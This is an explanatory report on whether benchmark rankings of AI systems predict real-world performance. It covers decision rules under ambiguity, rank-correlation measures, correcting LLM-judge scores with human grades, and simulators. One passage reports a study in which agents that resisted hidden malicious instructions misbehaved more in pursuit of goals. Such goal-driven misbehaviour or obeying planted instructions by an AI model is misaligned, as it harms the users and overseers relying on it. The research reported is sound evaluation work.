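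They calculated Harmony for 19 multiple-choice benchmarks and 36 AI systems from five families, including Llama 3 and Qwen3. They then removed questions that were too similar to others. Accuracy on PubMedQA, a set of questions about biomedical research, often changed significantly, while accuracy on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, changed little. Some of this difference may be because they removed more questions from benchmarks with low Harmony. They recommend publishing Harmony next to accuracy so that buyers can see when an overall score hides uneven results.

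### Objections

The most common complaint about robust rules is that someone has to choose the size of the ambiguity set. Van Oosten and Wang (2026), in *A unified decision model for Bayesian ambiguity and non-affine statistics*, add that worst-case evaluation does not by itself determine how the set should change with new information. They build the set from Bayesian beliefs, so it shrinks as evidence accumulates, but they need a separate adjustment for the possibility that all the models are wrong.

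Data from the target can help set the radius. *Calibrating Ambiguity Set via Diagnostic Transport for Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2026) sets it by how often the rule's predicted worst-case cost is at least as high as the actual cost. In its simulated purchasing problem, a large enough radius always passes this test, because it leads to buying the largest amount anyone could need. *Distributionally Robust Regret Optimal Control Under Moment-Based Ambiguity Sets* (2025) tried radii from 0.0001 to 10,000 on a control problem and found that the choice strongly affected performance. It concludes that nobody can calculate the best radius in practice, because that requires the true distribution.

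A buyer choosing among a few candidates may not need an exact radius. B is the robust choice for any radius from 0.049 to 0.615, so the buyer only has to judge whether the share of easy tasks could plausibly fall below two-thirds, and whether it could fall below 29%. A manager who knows the firm's work can probably answer those questions, though they would be harder with twenty kinds of task instead of two.

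Worst cases can also be irrelevant. Maximin picks D because of a firm with no easy tasks, and few firms are like that. The problem gets worse as the buyer allows for more possible errors. Hansen and Marinacci (2016) warn in *Ambiguity Aversion and Model Misspecification* that if the set of possible errors is too large, there may be little of value to say about the decision. For example, if the buyer thinks each system's success rates in real use could be anything from 0 to 1, every candidate has a worst score of 0 and a largest regret of 1, so neither rule can rank them.

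Minimax regret is often less pessimistic than minimising the worst-case cost. In the control experiments, two methods that minimised regret kept it low across the range of conditions tested, while a method that minimised the worst-case cost was too cautious. But *Globalized Adversarial Regret Optimization* (2026) argues that minimising regret can be too optimistic, because it may improve results in the best cases while worsening the expected and worst ones. Suppose only A and D are for sale, and the buyer's best guess is that 40% of tasks are easy. At that share D scores 0.60 and A scores 0.56, so a plug-in decision would choose D. If any share is possible, minimax regret chooses A because its largest regret is 0.30, against 0.35 for D, even though A scores lower at the buyer's best guess and its worst score is half of D's.

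Adding an option that the buyer will not take can also change the choice. Suppose a vendor offers system F, which succeeds on 30% of easy tasks and 70% of hard ones. If all tasks are hard, A trails the best system by 0.40 instead of 0.30. D's largest regret is still 0.35 and F's is 0.65, so the minimax regret choice switches from A to D, although neither A nor D has changed. The maximin choice is D with or without F.

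A defender of minimax regret can reply that F is relevant, because it shows that hard tasks can be done better and that choosing A gives up more than the buyer thought. Adding a system can also change the other candidates' regrets only if that system is the best for some mix. But a firm that follows the rule should settle which systems are available before it calculates regrets, or D's vendor could win the sale by getting F onto the list.

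## How is agreement between two rankings measured?

The rules in the previous section are for a buyer who doesn't know how well the benchmark has worked before. But sometimes someone has already tested the same candidates both on the benchmark and in real use. Researchers usually summarize such a comparison in one or two numbers, and their choice can make the same benchmark look excellent or useless.

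### Six measures

Let m again be a candidate's score under the model and t its true score. Pearson's correlation, r, measures how closely the points (m, t) follow a straight line:

r = Σ(m_i − m̄)(t_i − t̄) / √[Σ(m_i − m̄)² × Σ(t_i − t̄)²],

where m̄ and t̄ are the averages. It is 1 if the points lie exactly on a rising line, −1 if they lie on a falling one, and near 0 if there is no linear trend. An r of 1 doesn't mean that the scores are right. A benchmark that halves every true score has an r of 1, and so does one that adds 0.2 to each.

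Spearman's correlation is Pearson's correlation applied to the candidates' ranks instead of their scores (*A Weighted Correlation Index for Rankings with Ties*, 2014). It is 1 whenever both sets of scores put the candidates in the same order, even if plotting one set against the other gives a curve.

Kendall's correlation, τ, compares the candidates two at a time. If there are no ties,

τ = (pairs in the right order − pairs in the wrong order) / (all pairs).

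Nine systems form 36 pairs. With 2 pairs in the wrong order, τ is (34 − 2)/36 = 0.889, and with 6 it is (30 − 6)/36 = 0.667. Han and Kim (2026), in *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking*, compared five LLM judges with human voters and found one of these two values for four of them, so what looks like a large difference between those judges is a difference of four pairs. Pairwise accuracy, the share of pairs in the right order, equals (1 + τ)/2, which is 94% or 83% here. A τ of zero means an accuracy of 50%, no better than tossing a coin for each pair.

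Neither Spearman's nor Kendall's correlation depends on what a mistake costs. The regret of the top pick does, but it covers only the first choice. Mean maximum rank violation (MMRV) covers every candidate. Li, Hsu and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Real-World Robot Manipulation Policies in Simulation*, devised it to check whether a simulator ranks robot policies, the programs that control a robot, in the same order as real trials. For each candidate, they find every other candidate that the simulator puts on the wrong side of it and take the largest true margin. MMRV is the average of these margins:

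MMRV = (1/n) Σ_i max_j |t_i − t_j| × w_ij,

where w_ij is 1 if the simulator orders i and j wrongly and 0 otherwise. If it swaps two policies that succeed 80% and 79% of the time, each contributes 0.01 to the sum. If their true rates are 80% and 40%, each contributes 0.40. Li and colleagues wanted this distinction because small differences in robot trials are often only noise.

### Adding weak candidates

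Suppose the buyer adds four weak systems to A, B, C and D. They score 0.40, 0.30, 0.20 and 0.10 on the benchmark and 0.30, 0.20, 0.10 and 0.05 in real use. The benchmark correctly ranks the new systems relative to each other and below the original four.

| Measure | A to D only | With four weak systems |
|---|---|---|
| Pearson | −0.17 | 0.94 |
| Spearman | 0 | 0.88 |
| Kendall | 0 | 0.79 |
| Pairwise accuracy | 50% | 89% |
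| MMRV | 0.11 | 0.055 |
| Regret of the top pick | 0.11 | 0.11 |

The benchmark is no better at distinguishing A from B than before, and the regret is unchanged. The correlations rise because most of the 28 pairs now include a weak system, which is easy to recognise. MMRV halves because each new candidate adds zero to the average.

MMRV can also be low because the candidates perform similarly. Among systems within 2 points of each other, even a completely reversed ranking has an MMRV of at most 0.02. Researchers therefore tend to report it with a correlation. In *SimFoundry*, Ranawaka, Wong and colleagues (2026) report a mean Pearson correlation of 0.911 and an MMRV of 0.018 for their simulator. *A Practical Recipe Towards Improving Sim-and-Real Correlation for VLA Evaluation* (2026) reports both measures and Spearman's correlation.

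Clarke and Dietz (2024), in *LLM-based Relevance Assessment Still Can't Replace Human Relevance Assessment*, found the same inflation in a contest between 75 search systems. An LLM judge graded how relevant each search result was, and the τ between its ranking of the systems and the human assessors' ranking was 0.89. Among the 20 best systems, τ was only 0.51, so about 24% of the pairs were in the wrong order. Some of this drop may be due to chance, because the assessors graded results for only 27 queries. The best systems are also closer in quality, so any imperfect judge will reverse more pairs, and each reversal will usually matter less. The drop in τ therefore doesn't show that the judge grades results from good systems less accurately than results from bad ones.

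Adding candidates can also lower a correlation. In *Rankers, Judges, and Assistants*, Balog, Metzler and Qin (2025) built six artificial search systems from human relevance labels, with a controlled amount of error in all but the best. With Gemini 1.5 Pro as the judge, τ for these six was 0.60 on one dataset and 0.87 on another. Adding eight real search methods lowered τ to 0.08 and 0.14, because the judge overrated the seven that used language models. A correlation can therefore change when either the judge or the set of candidates changes.

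### The wrong winner

*PrimeSim* (2026) compares two world models, meaning learned simulators, on eight robot policies whose success rates in a standard simulator range from 29% to 85%. One world model, a fine-tuned video generator, gave success rates that had a Pearson correlation of 0.91 and a Spearman correlation of 0.90 with the standard simulator's. But it underrated the three strongest policies, scoring them 67.0%, 69.3% and 66.7% when their success rates in the standard simulator were 79%, 82% and 85%, and so ranked the best policy last of the three.

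A developer choosing among those three would lose only 3 points, which is about one standard error with 300 trials per policy. Someone who requires a 75% success rate would lose more, by rejecting all three policies when they are all good enough.

Some researchers use a version of Kendall's correlation that gives more weight to the top of the list. The formula in *Learning to Rank Scientific Documents from the Crowd* (2016) uses, for each candidate from second place down in the model's ranking, the share of the candidates above it that really are better. If the average of these shares is p, the top-weighted correlation is 2p − 1. The candidate in first place counts towards every share, so putting the wrong one there lowers the correlation most. For the eight systems in the table, the shares are 0, 1, 1/3 and then four 1s, which gives a correlation of 0.52, compared with 0.79 for the ordinary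 version. The lower figure is a better warning, but it still looks moderately good for a benchmark whose first choice is wrong.

### Too few candidates

A correlation from a handful of candidates is very uncertain, and a method by the statistician Ronald Fisher shows how much. It converts r into

z = ½ ln[(1 + r)/(1 − r)],

which has a standard error of about 1/√(n − 3) for n candidates. One adds and subtracts 1.96 standard errors and converts the two results back into correlations.

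*BWM* (2026) reports a Pearson correlation of 0.978 for a world model tested on five policies. Fisher's z is 2.249, with a standard error of 1/√2 = 0.707. The 95% interval for z is therefore 0.863 to 3.635, which corresponds to a correlation of about 0.70 to 0.999. With 30 policies and the same r, the correlation interval would be 0.95 to 0.99. Fisher's method assumes that the candidates are a random sample and that their scores follow a bell curve, so the interval for five hand-picked policies is only a rough guide.

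With three candidates, calculating the standard error requires dividing by zero, so there is no interval. *Persistent Robot World Models* (2026) reports correlations over three policies, based on five real trials of each policy per task. Two unrelated sets of normally distributed scores for three candidates will have a correlation above 0.9 about one time in seven. More trials per policy would make each score more precise, but testing whether the pattern holds beyond these three requires more policies.

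Low correlations can be just as uncertain. *Beyond Static Leaderboards* cites a contest for AI agents in which the organisers compared teams' ranks on a public leaderboard with their ranks on hidden tasks. In the part that tested how agents carry out plans, Spearman's correlation was −0.13. With only 13 teams, the interval runs from −0.64 to 0.45, which is too wide to conclude that the leaderboard failed completely. In the planning part, with 20 teams, the correlation was 0.69.

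### Which measure for which decision?

For a buyer of a single system, the useful measure is the regret of the top pick. One comparison gives only one value, and a regret of zero may be luck, so it is better to average the regret over many sets of candidates. If the buyer plans to test a shortlist before choosing, the relevant regret is what remains after that test. As a related check, *Beyond Static Leaderboards* suggests splitting the tasks at random many times and counting how often one of the top three systems on one part drops out of the top five on the other.

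Someone screening many candidates can tolerate a wrong winner. A firm that uses the benchmark to cut the eight systems in the table to four will keep the right four. The high correlations are not inflated for this firm, because it does have weak systems to reject. *Cheap IR Evaluation* (2020), a work on testing search engines, considers Spearman's or Kendall's correlation reasonable when the whole order matters, and a top-weighted correlation reasonable when the first few places matter most.

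Developers who track progress mostly compare a new version of a system with the previous one, so they need the pairwise accuracy for successive versions, which usually perform similarly, rather than for all systems. MMRV can show whether the benchmark reversed any large improvements. To know how much a system has improved, developers also need the relationship between m and t to be roughly linear. If the best systems already score close to 100% on a benchmark, progress will seem to stop even if it continues in real use and the benchmark still ranks the systems correctly.

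Rank alone can't show whether a system meets a safety threshold, because the best of ten systems may still be too dangerous to release, or all ten may be safe. In the planning part of the agent contest, ranks held up fairly well, but scores on the hidden tasks were on average 11.3 points lower. With that average drop, a team whose public score was 5 points above a threshold would have missed it by about 6 on the hidden tasks. An evaluator therefore needs to know the error in the score, especially near the threshold, and how often systems that pass the test fail in reality. *Robot Policy Evaluation for Sim-to-Real Transfer* (2025) proposes using Bayes' rule to calculate the probability that a policy's real success rate exceeds the threshold, given its simulated score. This requires a record of how simulated and real scores have compared for earlier policies.

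### Correcting a cheap score with a few real outcomes

An evaluator without such a record can collect a small sample of real outcomes and use it to correct the cheap score. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, show how to do this for any automatic predictor f, such as an LLM judge. Suppose the judge grades N tasks that no person has checked, and another n tasks that people also grade. If f(x) is the judge's grade for a task and y is the human grade, the estimate of the average human grade is

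(1/N) Σ f(x_i) − (1/n) Σ [f(x_j) − y_j],

where the first sum is over the N unchecked tasks and the second over the n checked ones. The second term is the judge's average error, which Angelopoulos and colleagues call the rectifier. The 95% interval is the estimate plus or minus

1.96 × √(v_(f−y)/n + v_f/N),

where v_(f−y) is the variance of the judge's errors and v_f is the variance of its grades.

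Suppose the judge passes B on 70% of 2,000 tasks drawn from real use. The firm's staff grade another 100 tasks. The judge passes 70 of those and the staff pass 60, because the judge wrongly passes 12 and wrongly fails 2.

| Method | Estimated success rate of B | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Judge alone | 70% | ± 2.0 points |
| Staff alone | 60% | ± 9.6 points |
| Both, by the formula | 60% | ± 7.3 points |

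The judge's own interval is the narrowest, but it does not include B's true rate of 60.5%. A buyer who relied only on the judge's grades would choose B to replace a team with a success rate of 65%. The corrected estimate is below 65%, which favors keeping the team, though its interval still includes 65%.

The correction can widen the interval if the judge is poor. If the judge had wrongly passed 20 tasks and wrongly failed 10, its average error would be the same, but the interval would be ± 10.7 points, wider than with the staff's grades alone. *PPI++* (Angelopoulos, Duchi and Zrnic, 2023) solves this problem by multiplying the judge's contribution by a weight λ, estimated from the data. Setting λ = 0 leaves out the judge, and λ = 1 gives the original formula. For the judge in the table, the best weight is about 0.73, which shrinks the interval slightly to ± 6.9 points.

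How much a judge can help depends on ρ², its squared correlation with the human grades. Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, gives the number of human grades that would be equally informative on their own as

n / [1 − ρ²(1 − n/N)],

where N is now the total number of tasks. In the example ρ² is 0.51, so the 100 human grades are worth about 190. Even if the judge graded a million more tasks, they would be worth only about 200. Han and Kim cite a proof by Dorner and colleagues that if a judge is no more accurate than the systems it evaluates, such corrections can never save more than half of the human grades.

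Based on simulations, Arawjo advises using a judge only if ρ² is at least 0.2, and preferably 0.4 or more. Evaluators should collect at least 15 human grades for each system, and ideally 30. They should choose the tasks for human grading at random and adjust the judge's instructions on different data, because a judge tuned on the same tasks used to check it will seem more accurate than it is.

Arawjo also insists on the correction when the judge agrees closely with people. In one demonstration with simulated data, a student tests whether plainer writing improves an AI system's feedback to users. The judge favours long answers and finds no real difference, scoring the plain version 0.08 points lower on a 25-point scale. Its agreement with human grades is high, at 0.83 out of a perfect 1. After a correction based on 15 human grades per version, the plain version leads by 1.43 points, with an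 interval from 0.53 to 2.32. The judge was right about most differences between answers, but its errors favoured one of the two versions, which may not be visible in an overall agreement score.

The method corrects the grades but not the choice of tasks. It assumes that the checked and unchecked tasks come from the same source, although Angelopoulos and colleagues extend it to some kinds of shift between the two. On the original benchmark, where the grading is perfect and only the mix of tasks is wrong, the correction would be zero and A would keep its score of 0.82. The human grades also have to be the right standard. *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges* (2026) allows LLM judges to replace people when little is at stake, but keeps expert ratings as the standard for safety assessment.

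A correction for one system may also be wrong for another. If the judge overrates B by 10 points, it may overrate a new system by 20 or not at all, so each new system needs its own human grades.

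## Do simplified benchmarks rank AI systems as real use does?

Most buyers rely on a public ranking instead of collecting human grades for every system they consider, so it matters how often such rankings hold outside the test that produced them. The longest record of this comes from image classification.

### New pictures, same order

By 2019, researchers had spent almost a decade choosing designs and settings by their scores on the same ImageNet test pictures, and many suspected that the scores had come to reflect quirks of those pictures. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) checked this by building a new test set. They took pictures from the photo site Flickr from about the same time as the originals, asked paid workers to select valid ones under the original instructions, and kept 10,000.

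The best program's score fell from 82.9% to 72.2%. On ImageNet's five-guess measure, the drop equaled about five years of progress. But the ranking hardly changed. The programs in 21st, 30th and 64th place all kept their ranks. The leader fell to third and the fourth-place program rose to first, but their scores on the original pictures differed by only 0.4 points, and chance can move a score on 10,000 pictures by about a point.

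The new scores lay close to the line new score = 1.11 × old score − 20.2, in percentage points, so a lead of 10 points on the old pictures became a lead of about 11 on the new ones. ImageNet therefore came close to meeting one of the conditions for a correct ranking, that its scores rise with the true scores.

The slope is also evidence against the suspicion about tuning. If that suspicion were right, the later, more accurate programs should have lost the most on new pictures, because they came after the most tuning. Instead, they lost slightly less than the others. Recht and colleagues think the new pictures were a little harder. When they kept only the easiest pictures from their pool, the programs scored almost exactly as they had originally.

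Changing the labels had a different effect from changing the pictures. ImageNet allows one correct label per picture, although about a fifth of the pictures could reasonably have several. *Are we done with ImageNet?* (2020) graded programs against new labels that allow more than one. The relationship between old and new scores was linear among the weaker half of the programs but weakened among the best. Several of the best programs agreed with the new labels more often than ImageNet's own labels did. When such a program contradicts the official label, it may well be right, but the benchmark counts it as wrong. A benchmark can therefore rank weak programs well but fail to rank programs that are more accurate than its labels.

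### Why a ranking needs less support than a score

A claim about rank is weaker than a claim about scores, so it needs less evidence. Freiesleben and Zezulka use this difference to explain what people may conclude from ImageNet. Treating a program's score as its accuracy at classifying pictures in general requires assuming that the score would stay the same on new pictures from the same source, that it would carry over to other collections and metrics, and that the ImageNet task represents image classification. The second assumption fails badly for scores, which drop sharply when the pictures change a little, but holds much better for ranks.

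Kornblith and colleagues (2019) tested 16 programs trained on ImageNet on other image-classification tasks and found that they ranked in almost the same order. Salaudeen and Hardt (2026) changed the training pictures too. They took six learning methods that had each raised scores on ImageNet and trained them on ImageNot, a collection of different pictures. The methods brought similar gains there, although the scores were much lower. They argue that stable rankings are enough to justify using a benchmark like ImageNet to track engineering progress. A researcher deciding whether to adopt a new method needs to know whether it beats the old one, and can measure its accuracy later on the data that matter.

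The argument has limits. Small corruptions of the pictures, such as added noise, sharply reduce accuracy, so nobody knows how far from ImageNet the ranking still holds. Salaudeen and Hardt also compared methods that were each trained on the new pictures before being tested, whereas someone who buys a finished program usually can't retrain it.

### Systems with different preparation

ImageNet came with a standard set of training pictures, but language model developers choose their own training data, and some include far more material resembling a given benchmark than others do. Each system's score then contains an error specific to that system, which depends on how much of this material it was trained on.

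Suppose system P can solve 60% of a kind of problem and system Q can solve 70%. P's developer trains it on many questions in one benchmark's format, which raises its score there by 15 points. P then leads that benchmark by 75% to 70%, and Q leads another benchmark by 70% to 60%. If Q gains as much from the same practice, it leads both.

Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues proposed this remedy, called "train-before-test", which gives every system training relevant to the benchmark before testing it. Wang and Heckel (2026), in *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks*, report that Zhang and colleagues found large disagreements between rankings on related benchmarks, and that this training made the rankings agree. It also removed apparent advantages of newer systems over older ones.

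Benchmark results depend on what the systems practise on. When Wang and Heckel trained one small system for a mathematics test on each of four training sets, its accuracy varied by more than 16%. They therefore propose a method that needs no training set. The system first learns the format of the test from a single question with its answer. It then answers each of the benchmark's questions many times, and training rewards the answers that match its most common answer to that question. The first example contains the only correct answer it is given. To check that systems did not merely adapt to the questions they were trained on, Wang and Heckel trained them on half of a test and scored them on the other half, and the two scores were almost the same.

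Systems ranked quite differently on GSM8K and MathQA, two tests of mathematical word problems, before this preparation, and much more similarly after it. Versions of Qwen2.5-Math-7B that developers had trained further to reason scored 27 points higher on average than the original before preparation, but the gap almost vanished afterwards. One exception was DeepSeek-R1-Distill, which was trained on a stronger system's answers and kept its lead.

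Whether the prepared ranking is right depends on how the buyer will use the system. A firm that plans to train a system on its own work needs to know how well each candidate does after training. For a firm that will use a system as delivered, unfamiliarity with the benchmark's tasks is a real weakness if the firm's own tasks are similar. If they aren't, earlier practice on the benchmark's format distorts the ranking in favour of some candidates. The method also requires changing a system's internal parameters, which outsiders usually can't do with the leading commercial systems. Two mathematics tests that agree may still share an error, just as three benchmarks can all overstate B's lead over A.

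### Different tasks and different graders

Agent benchmarks also often rank systems differently. *Beyond Static Leaderboards* cites an analysis by Bandel and colleagues (2026) that found correlations between 0.32 and 0.85 among rankings on six varied agent benchmarks. If scores follow a bell curve, two benchmarks with a Spearman correlation of 0.32 rank about 61% of pairs of systems in the same order, and a correlation of 0.85 raises that to about 83%.

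Benchmarks with similar tasks tend to agree more. *AgentVQA* (2026), a test of the visual skills that agents need, had a Spearman correlation of 0.67 with a general test of illustrated exam questions, 0.59 with a science test and 0.44 with a chart-reading test. But its spatial planning questions had a correlation of 0.895, over 12 systems, with an interactive benchmark of physical tasks. Chance may explain part of the difference, because the comparison used only 150 or 250 questions from each general test, and a score from 150 questions has a standard error of up to 4 points.

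The mix of tasks matters most when candidates are close. *Benchmarks Are Not Atomic* examined pairs of systems whose overall accuracy differed by no more than 5 points. The median overall difference was 1.24 points, but within a subject the two systems typically differed by 4.7 points, so changing the share of each subject can easily erase the overall lead. In all five applications the paper considered, a test with a suitable mix of questions produced a different top five from a balanced test.

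The research organisation Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into one scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra led Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 by 2 points on the overall index but trailed it by 3 on the software engineering benchmarks. A software firm that chose between them by the overall index would have picked the system that did worse on the tests closest to its work.

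Safety benchmarks may not share a common ranking of AI systems. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) ranked 12 systems on four benchmarks and measured agreement by Kendall's W, which is 1 when all the rankings are identical. W was 0.10, below the average of 0.25 expected for four unrelated rankings. In one pair of benchmarks, systems that better resisted malicious instructions hidden in the material they were given tended to misbehave more in pursuit of a goal, but this pattern was not statistically significant after correcting for the six pairs tested. The four benchmarks cover different risks, so a developer has to decide which risk matters before asking which agent is safest.

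Processing the answers differently can also change rankings, even when the tasks stay the same. *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* (Berriche, Shalby and colleagues, 2026) audited eight cybersecurity benchmarks with ten systems. One benchmark cut off every answer at the first line break. Qwen3.6 writes out its reasoning before it answers, so the benchmark recorded only blanks for it. Letting it finish and removing the reasoning before grading raised its score by 85.9 points. The fault could change the ranking because it affected only one of the ten systems, rather than lowering every score equally.

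Replacing one method of extracting answers with another changed a system's score by up to 79.7 points, but the median change was 1.3 points. Even so, in two pairs of similar tasks from different benchmarks, the paired tasks ranked the systems quite differently, with Kendall correlations of 0.29 and 0.24. This was mainly because only one benchmark gave partial credit and the two treated alternative names for the same thing differently.

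When Berriche and colleagues applied common rules to all eight benchmarks, nine of the ten systems moved at least three places on at least one of them. A typical move was probably smaller, since this counts only each system's largest move across the eight. The result also doesn't show which ranking is right, because others could reasonably choose different rules, for example on whether to use an LLM judge to recognise equivalent answers.

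Applying the same rules to every system doesn't fix a faulty task either. Ndzomga cites a review by Zhu and colleagues (2025), who found that seven of ten widely used agent benchmarks either let an agent pass without the ability being tested or gave credit for wrong results.

### Comparing systems and tracking one

A benchmark can be good for comparing a developer's system with its rivals but poor for showing whether a new version has improved. Sun and colleagues show this in a survey of 25 benchmarks. They estimated the difficulty of every task from the results of systems of widely varying ability, using the Bradley–Terry formula with the task's difficulty in place of one opponent's score.

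Let G be the length of the longest stretch of the difficulty scale, from 0 to 1, that contains no benchmark task. Suppose a new version of a system does better, by at least some fixed amount, on all tasks within a range of difficulty of width w. Sun and colleagues prove that enough attempts at the benchmark's tasks are guaranteed to reveal this improvement exactly when w is larger than G. In that case, at least one benchmark task must fall within the range. If w is no larger than G, the whole range may fall inside the gap. The new version may then do exactly as well as the old one on every benchmark task, so repeated attempts would not reveal the improvement.

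| Benchmark | Number of tasks | Distance from an even spread | Largest gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| CORE-Bench Hard | 45 | 0.036 | 0.113 |
| SWE-bench-Mini | 50 | 0.053 | 0.149 |
| HumanEval | 164 | 0.148 | 0.165 |
| MATH-500 | 500 | 0.164 | 0.058 |
| ScienceQA | 4,241 | 0.178 | 0.045 |

CORE-Bench Hard suits comparisons that call for an even spread of difficulty, but it has no tasks in a range that covers 11% of the difficulty scale. ScienceQA has an uneven spread, but its largest gap is small. Eight of the 25 benchmarks have a gap that covers at least 10% of the scale. Small benchmarks tend to have larger gaps, though HumanEval, a programming test with 164 tasks, has one of the largest.

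This result is compatible with the guarantee that a small enough change of mix cannot reverse a ranking, because the guarantee assumes the difference between two systems changes gradually with difficulty. Consider an improvement that starts at one edge of CORE-Bench Hard's gap, rises to 40 points in the middle and falls back to zero at the other edge. The difference between the two versions then changes by about 7.1 per unit of difficulty, so the guarantee covers only leads above 7.1 × 0.036, or about 25 points. The difference between two systems from different developers may well change gradually, but a developer who has just trained a system on one kind of problem has less reason to expect a gradual change between its old and new versions.

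The theorem describes a worst case. If training improves a system across a wide range of difficulty, its scores will rise on the tasks on either side of a gap. But the theorem does point to a drawback of Ndzomga's advice to keep only tasks of middling difficulty, which leaves out the hardest tasks, where later versions may make most of their progress. Sun and colleagues suggest filling gaps by having a language model rewrite existing tasks to a chosen difficulty and having people check the results. Adding three tasks to each of eight benchmarks reduced the total width of the three largest gaps by 21% to 39%.

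### Forecasts of real changes

The comparisons so far are between tests. Comparing a benchmark with real outcomes takes more work, because someone has to measure how the same systems perform outside it. *RehearsalBench* (Siddiqui and Perera, 2026) did this for forecasts of what happens when an organisation changes how it works. The benchmark simulates bank call centres using call records from 1999 to 2003 and assumptions about the effects of AI tools. AI systems forecast the effects of changes such as moving staff or adding an AI voice agent, and give a range that should contain the result four times in five.

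Siddiqui and Perera then gave 12 systems disguised accounts of 33 real changes, containing only information available before each change. In 16 of them, software teams adopted AI coding tools. The rest came from government call centres, workplace trials and an American bank. To keep the systems from relying on memory, the researchers first asked each one about the outcomes and excluded the cases it seemed to know.

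The rank correlation between the benchmark and the real changes was 0.92. The benchmark put 89% of the pairs in the right order. A ranking by price was right for 67% of the pairs, and the public leaderboard LMArena was right for 60% of the pairs it covered.

The correlation of 0.92 overstates how decisive the evidence is. Its 95% interval runs from 0.50 to 0.92, and it falls to 0.73 without the two changes at the American bank. The systems' scores on the real changes were also so close that a test for differences among them gave p = 0.07. But when Siddiqui and Perera shuffled those scores at random, they rarely matched the benchmark as well as the actual scores did (p = 0.0002), so the scores are unlikely to be only noise. The top and bottom of the ranking are therefore more reliable than the middle. The same five systems led both rankings and the same three came last, while Claude Sonnet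 5.5 fell from second to fifth among systems with nearly equal scores.

Both tests reward the same skill, giving narrow ranges that still contain the outcome, and this is one likely reason they agree. Systems that were overconfident about the simulated banks tended to be overconfident about real organisations too, and the share of a system's ranges that contained the outcome had a correlation of 0.78 between the two settings. If this skill raises both scores, the simulator can be wrong about modern call centres and still rank forecasters well.

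The same ranking would be a poor guide to choosing a system that makes plans. On the benchmark, GPT-6 Luna's forecasts improved on a forecast of no effect by 59%, and Claude Haiku 5.5's by 62%. But Haiku was among seven systems whose plans saved an average of 5% to 7% of the simulated banks' costs, while Luna's saved 0.7%. Siddiqui and Perera did not test any system's plans in a real organisation.

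### A tie on the index, a gap at work

In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) gave AI systems tasks that Epoch AI's staff regularly do, such as graphic design and planning research projects, and judged the results by the standards they expect of human work. In October, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 both averaged 65%, which fits their small difference on Epoch's index. In November, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reported on newer versions. GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2 were again roughly tied on the index, but Fable was 17 points ahead on Epoch's tasks. None of the six systems in the November test met the standard for employees, so Epoch could not have decided whether to hand over the work from a ranking alone, even a perfect one.

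When two systems tie on a benchmark, even a small difference between the errors in their scores can decide their order in real use. Hong and colleagues give three reasons why benchmarks differ from real work. First, benchmark designers often set the difficulty to show progress over earlier AI systems, not to compare AI with people. This makes scores hard to interpret but need not change the order. Second, designers prefer tasks that are easy to grade, which leaves out kinds of work where one system may be much better than another. Third, some developers train their systems for the benchmarks, which raises some scores more than others.

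The November result concerns one pair of systems and one employer. As with A and B, which system is better may depend on whose work they do. In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) tested systems on 206 tasks from 11 fields, including chip design, finance and law. They ranked GPT-6.2 Astra first overall but found it weak at software engineering. GDPx is also a benchmark, but its builders worked with specialists in each field to make the tasks representative.

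## Are simulators that are good for training also good for evaluation?

Most of the tests in the previous section consist of fixed questions, but many AI systems work with users or surroundings that respond to their actions. An assistant that changes airline bookings has to ask its user for details, and a robot moves the objects that it must pick up next. Developers test such systems in simulators because trials with real users and real robots are slow and expensive. They also train systems in simulators, often the same ones. Such a simulator is one wrong model with two uses, and researchers can measure how well it works for each.

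Balog and Zhai (2024), in *User Simulation for Evaluating Information Access Systems*, argue that an ordinary benchmark for search engines is already a crude simulated user, because it assumes, for example, that people recognise every relevant document in a list of results. A program that plays the user makes such assumptions explicit, and it can also ask follow-up questions or give up.

### Two aims for a simulated user

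*Towards a Formal Characterization of User Simulation Objectives in Conversational Information Access* (Bernard and Balog, 2024) defines separate aims for training and evaluation. For training, a simulated user should act as real users would in the same situation. For evaluation, an agent's success rate with simulated users should be close to its success rate with real ones.

Zhang and Balog's earlier definition required only that the simulator rank two agents correctly, which Bernard and Balog think is too weak. Suppose two agents succeed with 10% and 20% of real users. One simulator gives them 5% and 80%, and another gives them 15% and 25%. Both rank the agents correctly, but the second is much closer to the real rates. A buyer who only has to choose between the agents would do equally well with either simulator, but the first would mislead a buyer who requires a success rate of 50%.

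To test whether the two aims go together, Bernard and Balog used dialogues from five datasets on tasks such as finding a restaurant or a bus. They reduced each dialogue to a sequence of user queries, user feedback, agent requests and agent answers. For each dataset, they built an agent, a reference population of users and a simulated user from how often one action followed another. They then paired each agent with the four simulated users built from the other datasets, generated 500 dialogues per pair, and ran the whole procedure ten times.

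They measured likeness to the reference users in two ways, by comparing single responses and by comparing whole dialogues. This gave ten comparisons between a ranking of simulators for training and a ranking for evaluation. Kendall's correlation was negative in six of them, zero in one and positive in three. For one agent, the success rate estimated with the simulator that had the most lifelike single responses was off by 24 percentage points, while the estimate from the simulator that came third on that measure was off by 2.

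This is weak evidence that the aims conflict. Two unrelated rankings of four simulators correlate negatively 37.5% of the time, so six negative correlations out of ten could easily be due to chance. The result does suggest that lifelike behaviour doesn't guarantee accurate evaluation.

The success labels were also simulated, even for the reference users. Bernard and Balog gave each simulated user a personality, such as "impatient and critical", and calculated success from a formula that combined personality, the length of the dialogue and its last actions. They call the weights they chose somewhat arbitrary. Personality affected the calculated success but not what the simulated user did. If a ten-turn dialogue ends with an answer from the agent and feedback from the user, the formula counts it as a success for a positive user and a failure for a critical one, even if both users took the same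 actions. Some of the disagreement between the aims was therefore built into the experiment. Bernard and Balog also did not train any agents, so they used similarity to real users as a proxy for training value.

### Simulated customers and real ones

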